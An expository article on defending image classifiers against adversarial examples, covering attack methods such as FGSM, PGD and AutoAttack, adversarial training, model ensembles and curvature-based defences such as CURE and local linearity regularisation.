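# Low-curvature and diverse model ensembles as a defence against adversarial examples

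## What is an adversarial example, and what must a defence withstand?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the standard case, an attacker changes the pixel values of a photograph by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had recognised a ship now labels it a truck. Researchers have proposed many defences, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly refuted most of the papers proposing one.

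One family of defences combines several models and tries to make each one low in curvature and different from the others. A model has low curvature if its error changes almost linearly as the input changes. The models should differ enough that no single alteration to the input fools them all. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained for both properties at once in *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models*, and named the result the ensemble dispersed low-curvature model (EDLCM). Whether such a defence works depends heavily on how much the attacker may change the input and how much the attacker knows about the defence.

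### The budget and the score

A classifier gives each class a score for an image x with correct label y. A change δ makes x + δ an adversarial example if the top-scoring class is no longer y and δ stays within a fixed perturbation budget ε, meaning ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the usual choice, ε caps the change to each input value separately.

Zhao and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of 32-by-32 colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes at 64 by 64. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colours each). An image file stores each number as a whole level from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get a 0-to-1 scale. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, about 0.031, lets the attacker change every number by up to 8 levels, so a value of 120 can move anywhere between 112 and 128. A budget of ε = 0.01 is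 about 2.6 levels, which limits the same value to between roughly 117 and 123, and ε = 0.02 is about 5.1 levels, which limits it to between 115 and 125. Zhao and colleagues reported results at 0.005 and 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and at 0.01 and 0.02 on the other two datasets. Their harder CIFAR-10 setting allows a little under a third of the usual change, so any comparison of their percentages with results at 8/255 has to account for that difference.

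The ℓ2 norm instead limits the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defences, fixed ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞ on both CIFAR datasets. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker can change every value in a CIFAR-10 image by only about 2.3/255, or change a single value by half its range.

Both norms only roughly measure whether a person would notice a change, and real attackers need not keep their changes small under either. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but defend the convention, arguing that a model that fails against such restricted attacks will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

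Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Croce and colleagues point out that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so researchers instead report the share of images that a model still classifies correctly under a particular attack. If a classifier gets 9,000 of 10,000 test images right, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 5,000 of those, the reported robust accuracy is 40%. The true figure may be lower, since a better search might find adversarial examples for some of the remaining 4,000. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore always an upper bound, and a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is.

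### Climbing the loss

Attacks and training both use the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct class a high probability and large when it does not. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so it is about 0.11 at a probability of 90% and 2.3 at 10%. Training calculates how the loss changes with each of the network's weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and extends the same calculation to the pixels. This gives the input gradient, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per input value. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that value raises or lowers the loss, and its size shows how fast.

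If the loss were exactly linear around x, the worst change within an ℓ∞ budget would be easy to write down: push every value by the full ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

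Goodfellow and colleagues also explained why such a small push has such a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the push changes the output by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image with ε = 8/255, εn is about 96, so the output changes by about 96 times the average weight magnitude. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and would typically change the output by less than twice that magnitude, assuming the weights are similar in magnitude. In their best-known demonstration, they changed how GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, classified a photograph, using a push no bigger than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

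Real networks are not linear, and the direction that looks best at x may be a poor one halfway across the permitted region. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established it as the standard test. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats

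$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

where α is the step size and Π clips any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. (The basic iterative method, BIM, which also appears in the EDLCM experiments, is essentially the same procedure started from the original image.) Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

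That was too optimistic, at least for PGD as it was usually run. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a model is extremely confident. Their replacement, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a very large step (2ε) and keeps part of the previous movement as momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

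On its own APGD is a modest improvement. Across 43 defended models, the best fixed-step PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss, and APGD left 54.00%. The larger gains came from combining attacks that fail in different circumstances. Croce and Hein packaged four as AutoAttack:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD on a second loss, the difference of logits ratio, which compares gaps between the model's raw class scores (its logits). Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so sheer confidence cannot flatten it.
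- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it. On 49 published models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for a new defence and said that it was not the ultimate attack.

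### Training on the attack

A defender can use PGD too. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for the weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change to each image that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. In practice, for each batch, the procedure runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the images with their adversarial versions while keeping the correct labels, and makes one weight update. If the inner search were perfect and the resulting loss tiny, no permitted change could fool the model on those images. PGD only approximates the inner search, so training with it does not guarantee this.

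The method takes a lot of computation. Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per batch on CIFAR-10, so each batch needed roughly eight gradient calculations instead of the usual one. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the network kept 45.8% robust accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step PGD attack.

### Who is attacking

The 45.8% figure is for an attacker who can read the network's weights. The network looked far stronger when Mądry and colleagues attacked it with adversarial examples computed on other networks.

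| Attack, at ε = 8/255 | Computed on the network itself | Computed on a separately trained copy | Computed on a copy trained on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 56.1% | 67.0% | 85.6% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% | 64.2% | 86.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% | – | – |

All three columns of figures are for the same network with the same weights. The first column comes from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. The other two come from transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they also fool the target. Transfer attacks are a kind of black-box attack, as is Square Attack, which uses only the scores that the target returns. With a badly chosen substitute, the network's robust accuracy is 86.0%, barely below its accuracy on clean images.

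An adaptive attacker has the same access as a white-box attacker and also redesigns the attack around the defence. Running PGD with default settings on a model whose weights are public is a white-box attack, but not an adaptive one. An adaptive attacker considers why PGD might fail against the particular defence, then changes the loss, replaces a component that blocks the gradient, or uses an attack that doesn't need gradients. The difference between the two attacks is largest when a defence causes gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist but the gradients do not point to them.

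Researchers who publish a defence with its training method and code should expect this third attacker. Security engineers have followed Kerckhoffs' principle since the nineteenth century, which says that a system must stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to adversarial examples. They let a defender keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. This can include a random seed drawn fresh for each input, but not the design of the defence. They consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility".

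Assuming a weaker attacker is reasonable in some settings. The operator of a spam filter whose weights never leave its servers may care mostly about transfer and query attacks, and Carlini and colleagues accept that a study of that case would look quite different. But a transfer result supports only a claim about transfer. White-box robustness implies robustness to attackers who know less, but not vice versa. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, since an attacker needs only one that does. The attack must still stay within the stated threat model, so breaking an 8/255 defence with a change of 16/255 does not refute the original claim.

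Even an honest attempt at an adaptive evaluation can miss attacks that work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to circumvent all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although the designers of nearly all of them had tested them adaptively. The original evaluations had mostly reused attacks that had beaten some earlier defence, without working out what attack the new defence required. They concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated. That judgement dates from 2020, but it is a reason not to treat a good AutoAttack score as conclusive.

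Adversarial training has held up much better than most other defences. Athalye and colleagues' attacks reduced the Mądry defence to 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which did not invalidate the claims made for it. AutoAttack later reduced the public version of the model to 44.04%, three points below the reported figure, but several newer defences that had been reported as more robust scored well below that. Researchers therefore use adversarial training as the baseline, and later variants have raised that baseline considerably. A new defence is not an improvement on the original 2017 method if it is less accurate at the same perturbation budget under an equally strong attack.

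### Ensembles and how they decide

An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the outputs of several models, called its members, into one answer. Under averaging, the ensemble takes the mean of the members' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest mean. Under majority voting, each member votes for one class and the ensemble picks the class with the most votes.

Voting and averaging can give different answers, which affects how many members an attacker must deceive. If three members choosing between two classes give the correct one probabilities of 60%, 60% and 10%, a voting ensemble gets the image right by two votes to one. An averaging ensemble gives the correct class only 43% and gets the image wrong, although the attacker has deceived only one member. With probabilities of 45%, 45% and 95%, the vote is wrong and the average, 62%, is right. Zhao and colleagues average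 their members' outputs, yet state that the ensemble errs only if at least half the members are deceived. That is true of voting but not of averaging, where a single confidently wrong member can be enough.

The rule also affects how one attacks the ensemble. An average of differentiable models is itself differentiable, so FGSM, PGD and APGD apply to it as they do to a single network. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of this kind, made of twelve networks trained from different random seeds to read handwritten digits. It misclassified 91.1% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.25, a large budget even for that simple task. A vote count has no useful gradient, because a slight change to the image usually changes no votes. The usual workaround, according to *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models* (2020), is to add up the members' logits, attack that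 smooth sum, and use the resulting examples against the vote. An evaluator who ran PGD directly on the vote count would find very few adversarial examples, even if the members were fragile.

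## Why should a flatter loss surface make a model harder to fool?

An attacker limited to small changes to an image must raise the loss enough to flip the classification within a short distance. The distance needed depends on how much the loss must rise, how steep it is at the original image, and how quickly it gets steeper along the way, which is its curvature. The basic argument for low-curvature models is that the loss stays about as steep as it was at the original image, so the attacker has to change the image more.

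A "flat" loss surface here means one with low curvature. It can still be steep, but its steepness hardly changes as the image changes. For a CIFAR-10 image the input gradient has 3,072 entries, so describing how it changes takes a 3,072-by-3,072 table, the Hessian H. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which gradient entry i changes as input value j changes. Moving the image along an eigenvector of H changes the gradient only along that same direction, at a rate given by the eigenvalue. The loss bends sharply upwards along eigenvectors with large positive eigenvalues. If every eigenvalue is zero, the loss near the image is a tilted plane.

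### The distance to the nearest mistake

*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2018) turns this intuition into a pair of bounds for a two-class classifier. The classifier labels an image correctly as long as the loss stays below t = ln 2, about 0.693, the loss when it gives the correct label a probability of one half. An attacker therefore has to raise the loss by the margin c = t − ℓ(x). If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 90%, the loss is 0.105 and c is 0.588.

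Near x, they replace the loss by its second-order expansion, where g is the input gradient at x and r is the change to the image:

$$\ell(x+r) \approx \ell(x) + g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r$$

The smallest fooling perturbation r* is then the shortest change, in the ℓ2 norm, that lifts this approximate loss to the threshold:

$$r^* = \arg\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad g^\top r + \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^\top H r \ge c$$

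For the lower bound, suppose the attacker has the best luck possible. A change of length a gains at most ‖g‖a from the slope, which happens when it points along the gradient. It gains at most ½νa² from the curvature, where ν is the largest eigenvalue of H (assumed not to be negative), and this happens when it points along the matching eigenvector u. So no change can fool the model unless ‖g‖a + ½νa² ≥ c. For the upper bound, take one particular attack, a straight walk along u in whichever direction raises the loss. It gains |gᵀu|a + ½νa², and the shortest fooling change cannot be longer than the one this walk finds. Both limits solve the same quadratic, once with a starting slope s of ‖g‖ and once with a starting slope of |gᵀu|. The solution is

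$$D(s) = \frac{\sqrt{s^2 + 2\nu c} - s}{\nu}$$

and the bounds are D(‖g‖) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ D(|gᵀu|).

When the gradient lies exactly along u, the two bounds are equal and give the exact distance. With c = 1 and ‖g‖ = 1, that distance is (√(1 + 2ν) − 1)/ν. The table shows how it falls as ν grows, next to the upper bound for a gradient only half aligned with u (|gᵀu| = 0.5).

| Largest eigenvalue ν | Distance, gradient along u | Upper bound, gradient half aligned | Simplified lower bound |
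|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 | −1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | −7 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 | −23 |

Each further increase in curvature shortens the distance by less. Raising curvature from 0 to 1 shortens the distance by about a quarter, but halving the original distance takes a curvature of 4, and cutting it to a third takes 12. At high curvature, the slope at the starting point matters little, and the distance shrinks roughly as √(2c/ν). The direction of the gradient also matters less as curvature grows, so the second and third columns converge.

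The last column comes from a simpler lower bound that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give (the matching upper bound is c/|gᵀu|):

$$\|r^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{c}{\|g\|}\left(1 - \frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}\right)$$

The simplified bound is easier to read but nearly useless. It reaches zero at ν = ‖g‖²/(2c), which is 0.5 in the example, where the true distance is still 0.83. For larger ν it is negative and rules out nothing. The bound is this weak because it relies on a loose inequality for the square root. A sharper textbook inequality would move the zero to ν = 2‖g‖²/c, a value four times as large, but the full formula is barely harder to compute.

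### What the argument holds fixed

The bounds apply to models that have the same margin c and the same gradient g at x and differ only in curvature ν. No training method produces models that differ only in this way. A method that lowers ν will usually change c and g as well, which may help or hinder the attacker.

The bounds differ from the usual experiments in two smaller ways. They measure distance in ℓ2, whereas the usual budget is in ℓ∞. Changing each of 3,072 values by s gives an ℓ2 distance of about 55s, so a guaranteed ℓ2 distance of R guarantees an ℓ∞ distance of only about R/55. Also, with ten classes, no single loss threshold separates right answers from wrong ones. A loss below 0.693 still ensures a right answer and a loss above ln 10 (about 2.3) ensures a wrong one, but between those values the answer can be right or wrong.

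A more serious problem is that the quadratic expansion must stay accurate out to r*, and for confident models it often doesn't. One example is a two-class model whose score is a weighted sum of the inputs, with a weight vector of length 1. If the model is 99% confident on an image, the decision boundary is 4.6 units away. The gradient at the image is 0.01 and the curvature is 0.0099, from which the formula predicts a distance of 10.8. Doubling all the weights leaves every decision and the true distance unchanged, so the model is exactly as easy to fool. But its confidence rises to 99.99%, the loss at the image becomes much flatter, with curvature falling about 24-fold, and the predicted distance rises to 58.

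So low curvature at a single point can come from the model's confidence alone. The curvature would have to stay low across the whole region within the attacker's reach. If β is an upper limit on curvature everywhere in that region, replacing ν with β gives a lower bound that holds without approximation. Curvature-based certificates rely on such limits.

### Can a model be too linear?

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on linearity, with good evidence. They trained logistic regression, whose score is exactly linear in the pixels, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of images after an FGSM perturbation of ε = 0.25. They suggested that more non-linear models would resist attacks better. Four years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that robust networks are the more linear ones, and called this "somewhat surprising".

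The formula resolves most of the conflict. When the curvature ν is zero and the gradient lies along the attack, the distance to a mistake is c/‖g‖. Zero curvature is the best case for a given gradient, but the gradient can still be arbitrarily large. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the relevant size is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, which is large for logistic regression on images even though its score has no curvature. Adversarial training therefore has no curvature to remove from the score of such a model. As Goodfellow and colleagues showed, it amounts to subtracting ε times the sum of the absolute weights from each example's margin, and training can reduce this penalty only by shrinking the weights relative to the scores.

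The two groups also meant linearity over different ranges. A linear classifier has the same slope everywhere, so to separate 3s from 7s it must slope as much at the images themselves as between them. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that shallow linear models cannot stay constant near training images while giving different outputs for different images, but that deep networks can. Ideally, the loss is straight and nearly level around each image and bends between images. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a different argument to reach a similar requirement, that the loss must curve sharply in regions away from the data for a model to stay robust beyond a small neighbourhood. A model with low curvature everywhere could not be both accurate and level at the data.

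### Adversarial training straightens the loss

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues began by looking at what adversarial training does to a network. They trained a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They then trained it for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on adversarial examples from DeepFool, an attack that searches for a short path across the decision boundary. Before and after this adversarial training, they computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images.

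Before the extra training a few eigenvalues were large and the others small. Afterwards the large ones had fallen steeply. They published these profiles as curves without stating the values, so there is no single "before and after" number to quote, but the same drop appeared on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The effect on attacks is easier to put in figures. These are robust accuracies at ε = 4/255, half the usual budget:

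| CIFAR-10, ε = 4/255 | FGSM | DeepFool | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 38.0% | 11.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After | 61.0% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, 20 steps of PGD do nearly 38 points more damage than one FGSM step. After adversarial fine-tuning, the gap is about 4 points. If the loss is nearly linear, the gradient barely changes over the course of the attack, so recomputing it at each step gains little. Attacks on the fine-tuned network are easy to compute, but most still fail.

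They also measured how closely the gradient aligns with the most curved direction, u. Over 1,000 test images, the average absolute cosine between them was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions in 3,072 dimensions. So for the fine-tuned network, the upper and lower bounds nearly coincide, and an attacker's initial direction is close to the one in which the slope grows fastest.

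### Penalising curvature directly

Adversarial training lowers curvature, which might be why it works or might only be a side effect. To find out, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built CURE (curvature regularisation), a training method that lowers curvature without training on the loss at adversarial examples, and checked whether it made models more robust.

The natural penalty is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is zero only when the loss is locally straight in every direction. Computing H in full for every training image would cost far too much. But the sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, and the product Hz does not require H. It is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves along z, so two gradients are enough to estimate it:

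$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h}$$

Averaging over many random z would still be slow, and mostly wasted, because only a few directions have much curvature. CURE therefore uses one direction per image, and the alignment figures suggest which one. It takes the sign of the gradient, the same direction as FGSM, scaled to length 1. (The plain gradient gave almost identical results; they preferred the sign because they meant to test against ℓ∞ attacks.) The penalty is

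$$L_r = \left\|\nabla \ell(x+hz) - \nabla \ell(x)\right\|^2, \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))\|}$$

and training minimises the ordinary loss plus a constant times L_r. That constant, 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for a larger WideResNet, also absorbs the division by h².

The size of the step h matters because many networks consist of exactly linear pieces joined at kinks. Inside a piece, the second derivatives of the class scores are zero, however jagged the function is as a whole. A very small h would miss the kinks, whereas a larger one compares gradients on either side of them and so measures bending at the scale of an attack. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and kept it there for the remaining fifteen. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, a step of length 1.5 moves each value by 0.027. On a 0-to-1 scale that is about 7/255, close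 to the usual attack budget. They state that pixel values run from 0 to 255, but on that scale the step would be a small fraction of one level, so they probably used a 0-to-1 scale.

CURE resembles adversarial training with FGSM, since both use a point one step from the image along the sign of the gradient. FGSM training lowers the loss at that point, but a network can achieve this by bending its loss surface so that the loss is low there and still high at neighbouring points. CURE penalises this bending by requiring the gradient at that point to match the gradient at the original image. CURE needs two backward passes per update, compared with around ten for training with a strong attack.

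Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the results were as follows. The adversarial training figures are the ones that Mądry's group had published.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| WideResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

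On SVHN, CURE raised robust accuracy against ten-step PGD from 0.9% to 28.4% at the larger budget of 12/255, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. During fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose as curvature fell. Estimated curvature over all directions also fell, though the penalty covered only one direction.

These results suggest that low curvature is more than a by-product. Twenty epochs of training with the curvature penalty gave a network with no robustness most of the robustness that adversarial training provides. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues guessed that the remaining gap may come from effects beyond second order, or from badly chosen settings for h and the penalty's weight.

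### Whether the robustness was real

Any defence that reshapes gradients raises the suspicion of gradient masking, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the WideResNet for it. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps instead of 20 lowered robust accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, an attack that estimates a search direction from the model's outputs alone, left robust accuracy at 44.5%. If the gradients had been misleading, SPSA should have done better than PGD because it doesn't use them, but it did worse. The two attacks also reached similar losses on nearly every image in a batch of 1,000.

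Croce and Hein tested CURE independently with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracy of 38.50% for the public WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18. These results are 2.9 and 2.6 points below the published figures, a drop similar to that of Mądry's adversarially trained network. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, left the CURE WideResNet at 47.69% when run alone, far higher than the gradient-based parts did. So CURE's robustness was real, and its published figures were about as accurate as those for adversarial training. But the WideResNet was less robust than the adversarially trained network, which kept 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack.

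CURE shows that a curvature objective can give a single network real white-box robustness at the full 8/255 budget. This is the most encouraging curvature result for ensembles, because Zhao's group trained every member of EDLCM with such an objective.

### From curvature to local linearity

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, kept the idea and dropped the second derivatives. They measure directly how far the loss departs from a straight line anywhere within the budget:

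$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right|$$

If the loss were exactly linear across the permitted region, γ would be zero. For any permitted δ it then follows that

$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$$

The one-line proof adds and subtracts the linear term, then applies the triangle inequality. The bound clearly improves on the second-order bounds because it holds exactly, without assuming that the loss is quadratic, and uses the ℓ∞ budget that attackers face. In practice, though, finding γ means maximising over the whole region. Qin and colleagues approximate this maximum with PGD, which may underestimate it, so the proven inequality gives no guarantee when used with a measured γ.

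The bound again has two parts, the slope of the loss and how far the loss departs from a straight line. The paper's method, the local linearity regulariser (LLR), penalises both. In each update, it searches for the permitted change δ at which the linear prediction is worst, then adds two terms to the ordinary loss: the size of the prediction error at δ and the size of the slope term, |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

They also showed why CURE didn't need a slope term. For cross-entropy, the slope term is at most √(2γ/p), where γ is the limit on the loss's departure from linearity and p is the probability of the correct class. This bound ignores the error in approximating the loss locally as a quadratic. A nearly linear loss therefore can't be very steep, at least around images that the model classifies correctly. Suppose p is 90% and γ is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.105, the slope can add at most 0.47, and the departure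 from linearity can add at most 0.1. The loss then stays below 0.68, just under the 0.693 at which the probability of the correct class falls to one half.

The argument for low curvature holds the gradient fixed, but with cross-entropy the two tend to fall together, so part of the benefit may come from a smaller gradient. Removing the slope term from LLR lowered robust accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 (51.13% to 49.38%) and by 5.7 points on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes (47.0% to 41.3%). Straightness alone therefore accounted for most of the robust accuracy on both datasets, but the slope term contributed more on ImageNet.

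The clearest evidence for the method comes from networks that Qin and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with only one or two PGD steps per update. Adversarial training with so few steps produced a γ of around 10 and 0% robust accuracy under their strongest attack, because the network had learned to make its loss jagged where the weak attack would search. With four or more steps, γ dropped to around 0.1 and robust accuracy rose to about 46%. When they instead used two steps to find the worst departure from linearity, with no slope term, robust accuracy was 44.5%. With one step, this approach reached only 1.6%.

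For the main CIFAR-10 comparison, they retrained the rival methods on the same 40-layer network and attacked all of them with the same 200 steps and 20 random starts. The untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class scores highest. The multi-targeted attack tries every wrong class in turn and is stronger. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that explicitly weighs accuracy on clean images against robustness.

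| Training, ε = 8/255 | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.27% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| TRADES | 88.11% | 51.65% | 50.53% |
| CURE | 84.45% | 47.69% | 45.51% |
| LLR | 86.28% | 54.95% | 52.81% |

LLR did best, beating TRADES by 2.3 points. CURE did better here than in its own paper, probably because the network and training schedule were different, but it still came last. Qin and colleagues stressed that LLR loses little when the attack gets stronger (2.1 points, compared with 5.5 for adversarial training) and attributed this to its straight loss surface. The table only partly supports that explanation, since TRADES lost even less.

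LLR's figure was the only published result that AutoAttack did not lower. In their independent test, Croce and Hein measured 52.84%, within 0.03 points of the original figure. They noted that the original evaluation had used far more computation than theirs.

LLR's gains were largest on ImageNet at 4/255, where it classified 47.0% of 1,000 attacked images correctly, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. It trained in 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 chips, because it needed only two steps per update, while adversarial training used 30. LLR had no advantage at 16/255, where every method Qin and colleagues tested stayed below 8%, and it also had the lowest clean accuracy. LLR saved little training time on CIFAR-10, because the best model needed 15 steps per update.

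Later work mostly used local linearity to prevent a failure in fast adversarial training. When researchers train with single FGSM steps, robust accuracy can collapse within one epoch as the loss becomes sharply less linear, which is called catastrophic overfitting. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) proposes a linearity penalty and a scaled step size to prevent the collapse. But Sivashankar (2021), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, found with a simple network that high local linearity might be sufficient to prevent it but was not necessary, so a lack of linearity does not by itself show that a network is fragile.

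### Curvature over the weights is a different quantity

So far, curvature has meant how the loss bends when the *image* changes. A larger literature, on "flat minima", covers how the loss bends when the network's *weights* change, usually because flatness there seems to help a model do well on new data. These are different kinds of curvature, but work on one is easily miscited as evidence for the other because both literatures refer to the curvature of the loss and compute Hessians. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the input Hessian has 3,072 rows and the weight Hessian has millions.

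A flatter loss surface might make a model harder to fool because changing the input is equivalent to changing the weights. If the first layer multiplies the image x by a weight matrix W, adding δ to x has the same effect as adding Wδxᵀ/‖x‖² to W. If the loss changes little when the weights are disturbed in this way, it should also change little under the attack. However, the equivalent disturbance is different for every image, while flatness over the weights is normally an average over the data.

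Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, drew on earlier results to state the connection as a bound. Write G_x and G_θ for the main parts of the input Hessian and the weight Hessian, the parts built from first derivatives of the network's outputs. Then, averaging over the data,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lambda_{\max}(G_x)\right] \le \frac{1}{k(x)}\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{tr}(G_\theta)\right]$$

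The left side is the largest input curvature, and the trace on the right is the total weight curvature. The factor k(x) is a sum over layers, and a layer's term is large when the signal entering it is large relative to that signal's sensitivity to the input and the size of the layer's weights. Low weight curvature therefore implies low input curvature only if k(x) is not small. The bound does not imply the converse, so a model can have low input curvature and high weight curvature.

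Mehrpanah and colleagues combined this with a known property of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure: near the end of training, a larger learning rate keeps total weight curvature lower. A large learning rate should then lower input curvature without extra computation. The argument assumes that k(x) does not fall as the learning rate rises, which they checked on a three-layer network for handwritten digits, and it does not cover adaptive training procedures. They measured how much an attacker could change the network's *explanations*, maps of the pixels that drove a decision. On a ResNet-50, the larger learning rate cut this sensitivity from 0.61 to 0.10, on a scale that ends near 2. Since such maps come from input gradients, this is fair evidence of steadier gradients. They did not test whether the classifications became harder to flip.

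The choice of loss also matters. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) examines how flat the loss on adversarial examples is with respect to the weights, and warns that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to correlate with robustness.

Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, studied a third kind of curvature, the curvature of the non-linear activation function that each unit applies to its input. ReLU, the common choice, outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, so it has a sharp corner at zero. The researchers adversarially trained networks with smooth activation functions whose maximum second derivative they could set, then tested them with AutoAttack at 8/255. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, on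 both CIFAR datasets and with three kinds of adversarial training. At a value of 7, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 54.79%, compared with 51.37% for ReLU.

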